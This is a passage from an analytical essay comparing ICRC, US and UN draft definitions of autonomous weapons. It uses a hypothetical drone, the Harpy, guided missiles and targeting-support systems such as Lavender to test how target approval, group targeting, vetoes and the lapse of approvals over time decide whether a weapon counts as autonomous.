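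This use is not autonomous under any of the three definitions. Because the operator determines the specific target, it falls outside the ICRC's definition and within the exclusion in the UN text, and the drone is semi-autonomous under US policy. The drone can do more than this, but the table entries cover only this use.

In the next row, the operator sees six military lorries on a road and orders the drone to attack the convoy. The drone chooses which lorry to hit, so it selects on the successive-choices reading. It doesn't select on the final-decision reading, because the operator has already decided to engage the group. The order satisfies US policy if the convoy is a discrete group, and the June UN text excludes a system when people have determined the "group of targets".

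The ICRC's position is harder to establish. In its paper, the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with weapons whose user chooses a specific target, and doesn't discuss groups. In the expert group's debate on 31 August 2026, Panama and Colombia credited the ICRC with a proposal to change the UN exclusion to "group of specific targets", according to the automatic United Nations transcript. That wording implies that people should have determined each lorry. The ICRC would probably not call the drone autonomous if the operator knows the six lorries individually, but it might if the operator knows only that some lorries are travelling together.

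When the operator instead approves an area ("any launcher in this valley before noon") or a class ("any launcher of this model"), the answer is yes under every reading, because nobody has decided on a particular launcher and a match with the profile triggers the attack. Sari describes the same transition in homing weapons. A guided weapon starts to become an autonomous one when its launch settings let the seeker attack any member of a class within a search area.

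### Firing unless someone objects

A system that attacks unless a person vetoes the attack, like the drone at the third headquarters, is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. The US definition covers it as an operator-supervised system.

The ICRC's survey of current practice gives a strong reason for this. Its examples of existing autonomous weapons include close-in guns that shoot down missiles and active protection systems that do so to defend vehicles. Many of these weapons let a person cancel or suspend an attack. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. If the power to cancel counted as human intervention, the definition would exclude nearly every autonomous weapon now in use.

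The result is odd, though. An operator with ten minutes before each attack might study every target and veto a third of them. That operator would have much more influence over what the army hits than one who must approve each target within four seconds. Yet the veto system is autonomous and the approval system is not, unless its approvals are too perfunctory to count as interventions.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is clearer when the operator can't respond. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a drone that needs approval doesn't attack, but a drone that attacks unless vetoed hits all the targets it was going to attack, including the third of them that the operator would have stopped. The same happens if the operator faints or looks away. A reviewer can test which kind of system it is by disconnecting the operator, without having to judge how carefully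 anyone works.

### The Harpy and the fire-and-forget missile

The Harpy loitering munition is the easiest system to classify. Sari notes that it treats a match with its library as both validation and approval, two steps that people perform separately in NATO's targeting cycle. It therefore selects targets under the final-decision reading as well as the others. A system like this makes a choice even when only one hostile radar is transmitting, because it passes over signals that don't match. If several are transmitting, it may also have to choose between them.

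The September UN text requires an engagement that "results in loss of life", but the chair said that the words "is capable of" also govern the manner of engagement, according to the United Nations transcript. Although the Harpy attacks equipment, the radars it destroys often have crews, so it is capable of killing people even if a particular strike kills nobody.

A "fire-and-forget" missile needs no guidance from its operator after launch, but the label is little help in determining who chose the target. Sari compares several similar weapons. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb, flies to coordinates people have fixed in advance and cannot select a target. The AGM-88, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, uses its sensor to hit a radar the crew has already identified. Some other missiles find the target only after launch. The United States told the expert group that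 operators generally fire these when they expect the missile to "lock on" to the target they intend to strike.

On the broad reading, a missile with a seeker does part of the selecting because it searches for and tracks its target. A bomb that flies to coordinates does none, so the table's "in part" applies only to missiles with seekers. On the other readings, the operator has already selected the target. Locking on to a chosen target is not enough to make a weapon autonomous under any of the three definitions.

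*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists anti-radiation missiles, the class that includes the AGM-88, among the weapons that the usual definition covers. This appears to conflict with Sari's view, but the article and Sari are describing different uses. A crew that has located one radar and fires at it has selected the target. If the crew instead fires the same missile towards a district to hit whichever radar switches on, the missile is being used like the Harpy and belongs in the same row.

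A UN panel described the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition reportedly used in Libya in 2020, as having a "fire, forget and find" capability. The word "find" distinguishes an autonomous weapon, which has to find something to attack, from a guided missile, which only has to find again the target its crew has already chosen. Sari cautions that the panel's account, even if correct, doesn't show that the munition performed the whole selection process on board. It didn't need to do that to meet the definitions, since the Harpy doesn't either and still meets them.

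### Where the meaning of "select" changes the answer

The Gospel, Lavender and the drone whose operator approves each target all select targets under the broad reading, but not under the final-decision reading. The missile with a seeker selects targets only under the broad reading. None of these systems is an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions, because in each case people determine the specific target before the attack.

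The drone has the same sensors, software and warhead in all three rows, but its classification changes from not autonomous to autonomous as the operator's order goes from a particular lorry to any lorry of a certain type. The meaning of "select" doesn't cause this change, because on the broad reading the drone selects in all three rows.

Group approval is the only row where the classification could depend on how "select" is read. If selecting means deciding to engage, the operator selected the convoy and the drone selected nothing. If selecting includes choosing between the lorries, the drone, once activated, selects a lorry and engages it without further intervention, so it meets the basic definition of an autonomous weapon. US policy avoids this result by stating that an operator can select a group, and the June UN text avoids it with its exclusion. The ICRC's definition has no such provision,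 so its entry is "unclear".

Landmines cause a similar disagreement. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons, but Sari thinks they select nothing, because they react to pressure or proximity without comparing possible targets. If selection requires a choice, as the successive-choices reading says, an ordinary mine seems unable to meet a definition that includes the word "select".

In 2025, SIPRI published a comparison of autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun. Its main classification agrees with the table because SIPRI reads the UN draft as excluding decision-support systems. On that reading, the draft covers the Harpy but not the Gospel or Lavender. According to Sari, Blanchard and Bruun define decision support much as the ICRC does and treat reliability as a core risk of AI in targeting.

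That risk exists in both categories. A classifier that mistakes crane lorries for launchers makes the same mistake whether it sends the result to an officer or to a warhead, although the officer has a chance to notice. This supports regulating the software's reliability in both cases, but it doesn't show that both are autonomous weapons.

Sorting systems into decision support and autonomous weapons is also less helpful for the drone, because its category depends on what the operator approves. If the operator approves each target, the drone's software supports a decision in much the same way as the Gospel, but if the operator approves an area, the same software selects targets for an autonomous weapon. An army that classified the drone only once, on delivery, would misclassify it on some missions.

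### How specific a group has to be

Everyone in the UN debate who addressed the point treated a weapon as autonomous if it acts on an order that names a class of targets, as when a commander approves any launcher in a district. Delegations disagreed about whether a weapon is also autonomous when an operator approves a convoy of twelve vehicles on one road without examining each vehicle, or when an officer approves a list of eleven launchers scattered across a district after examining every one.

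On 31 August, Bangladesh objected to the phrase "specific group of targets" because it could let a system pick out individual targets within a broader category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had determined each member. The eleven launchers meet this wording because the officer examined each of them, but the twelve vehicles meet it only if somebody has determined each one.

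Norway's narrow reading treats one convoy on one road as a group, but not scattered targets, which leads to nearly the opposite classification. Depending on which delegation's wording a state adopts, the same drone could count as autonomous when it attacks the convoy but not when it attacks the launchers, or the reverse.

Some states thought the wording mattered less. Spain said that inserting "specific" before "group" added nothing, because the text already implied it. South Korea would accept the chair's wording if states shared a general understanding of what it meant. The chair then explained on 4 September that the phrase covered only groups that the personnel "have themselves determined". The convoy fits this explanation, since the chair's example was a particular formation. The list of launchers seems to fit too, since the officer determined every entry on it.

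The chair's word "themselves" is also hard to apply when software proposes the group. Suppose a program detects that eleven launchers move and transmit together, labels them as one battery and submits the battery to an officer for approval. It is unclear whether the officer who approves it has determined the group or only accepted the program's grouping. The chair was contrasting groups with classes, which suggests that people need only settle the membership before the attack, regardless of who or what first suggested it. A state that wanted stricter rules could still argue that people who merely accept a grouping haven't determined it themselves.

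If a group is defined as whatever is travelling along a road, the drone will treat a bus that joins the convoy as part of the group. Bangladesh's approach prevents this by requiring people to determine each member, provided that the drone can still distinguish those members when it attacks. Norway's approach requires the members to share a place and time, which makes it harder to pass off a long machine-generated list as a group.

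Limiting the number of attacks doesn't solve the problem. An order to destroy "this convoy, and no more than twelve vehicles" still lets the drone hit eleven lorries and the bus. As with Tan's scattered tanks, the deciding factor is whether the drone can still recognize the group's members.

### How long an approval lasts

An operator may determine a target very precisely some time before the strike. Ireland told the expert group that the longer a system operates, and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's assessment of the target becomes. Ireland thought the exclusion for human-determined targets left a loophole in such cases, and supported Brazil's proposal to also mention the moment and circumstances of the attack. New Zealand wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly, so that a system covered by it would not escape safeguards that otherwise applied.

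Suppose an officer approves a strike on a launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, and the drone then loses sight of it. After ten minutes the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 11,300 square kilometres. If every 100 square kilometres contains one crane lorry that also fits the profile, there would be about three such lorries in the area after ten minutes and 113 after an hour. If the drone attacks the first match it meets, and is equally likely to meet any of them first, its chance of hitting the approved launcher is about one in four after ten minutes and less than one in a hundred after an hour.

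These figures are upper limits on the search area, since roads and hills would keep the launcher closer. They still show how, once the drone is looking for anything that matches, approval of a particular object can become approval of a class without anyone changing the order. Whether the drone has kept track of the target matters more than how much time has passed, because a drone could follow a launcher for six hours or lose it in one minute.

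Sometimes the target stays the same but its legal status changes, for example when soldiers in a building surrender. The weapon is still attacking the object that people determined, so the change doesn't make it autonomous, but the attack may have become unlawful. The ICRC says users of autonomous weapons must take account of all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike, and can do so only under strict limits. An officer who approves one target for the next six hours faces much the same difficulty, although the weapon is not autonomous.

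In Abraham's reporting on Lavender, officers said that another system alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home, and that the army sometimes bombed the home after the person had left. These strikes were not autonomous under any of the definitions, because people had determined the target. But the target they approved was a person, and the bomb was aimed at a house that the person was no longer in.

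Adding a timing condition to the UN exclusion would deal with some of these cases, though states disagreed about its effect. Belgium worried that it would put more autonomous weapons outside the description, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. That seems to be a mistake, because fewer systems will qualify for the exclusion if people must determine both the target and the timing. China objected to the condition for this reason.

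A time limit would also ignore whether the drone has kept the target in sight. A one-hour limit would end the approval to strike a launcher that a drone has watched continuously for 61 minutes, but would allow a strike 59 minutes after the drone lost sight of it. An army could instead make each approval lapse when the system loses track of the target, and require a person to confirm the target again before the attack. Engineers can build that rule into the drone, and a reviewer can test it by hiding a vehicle behind a hill and driving out a different one.
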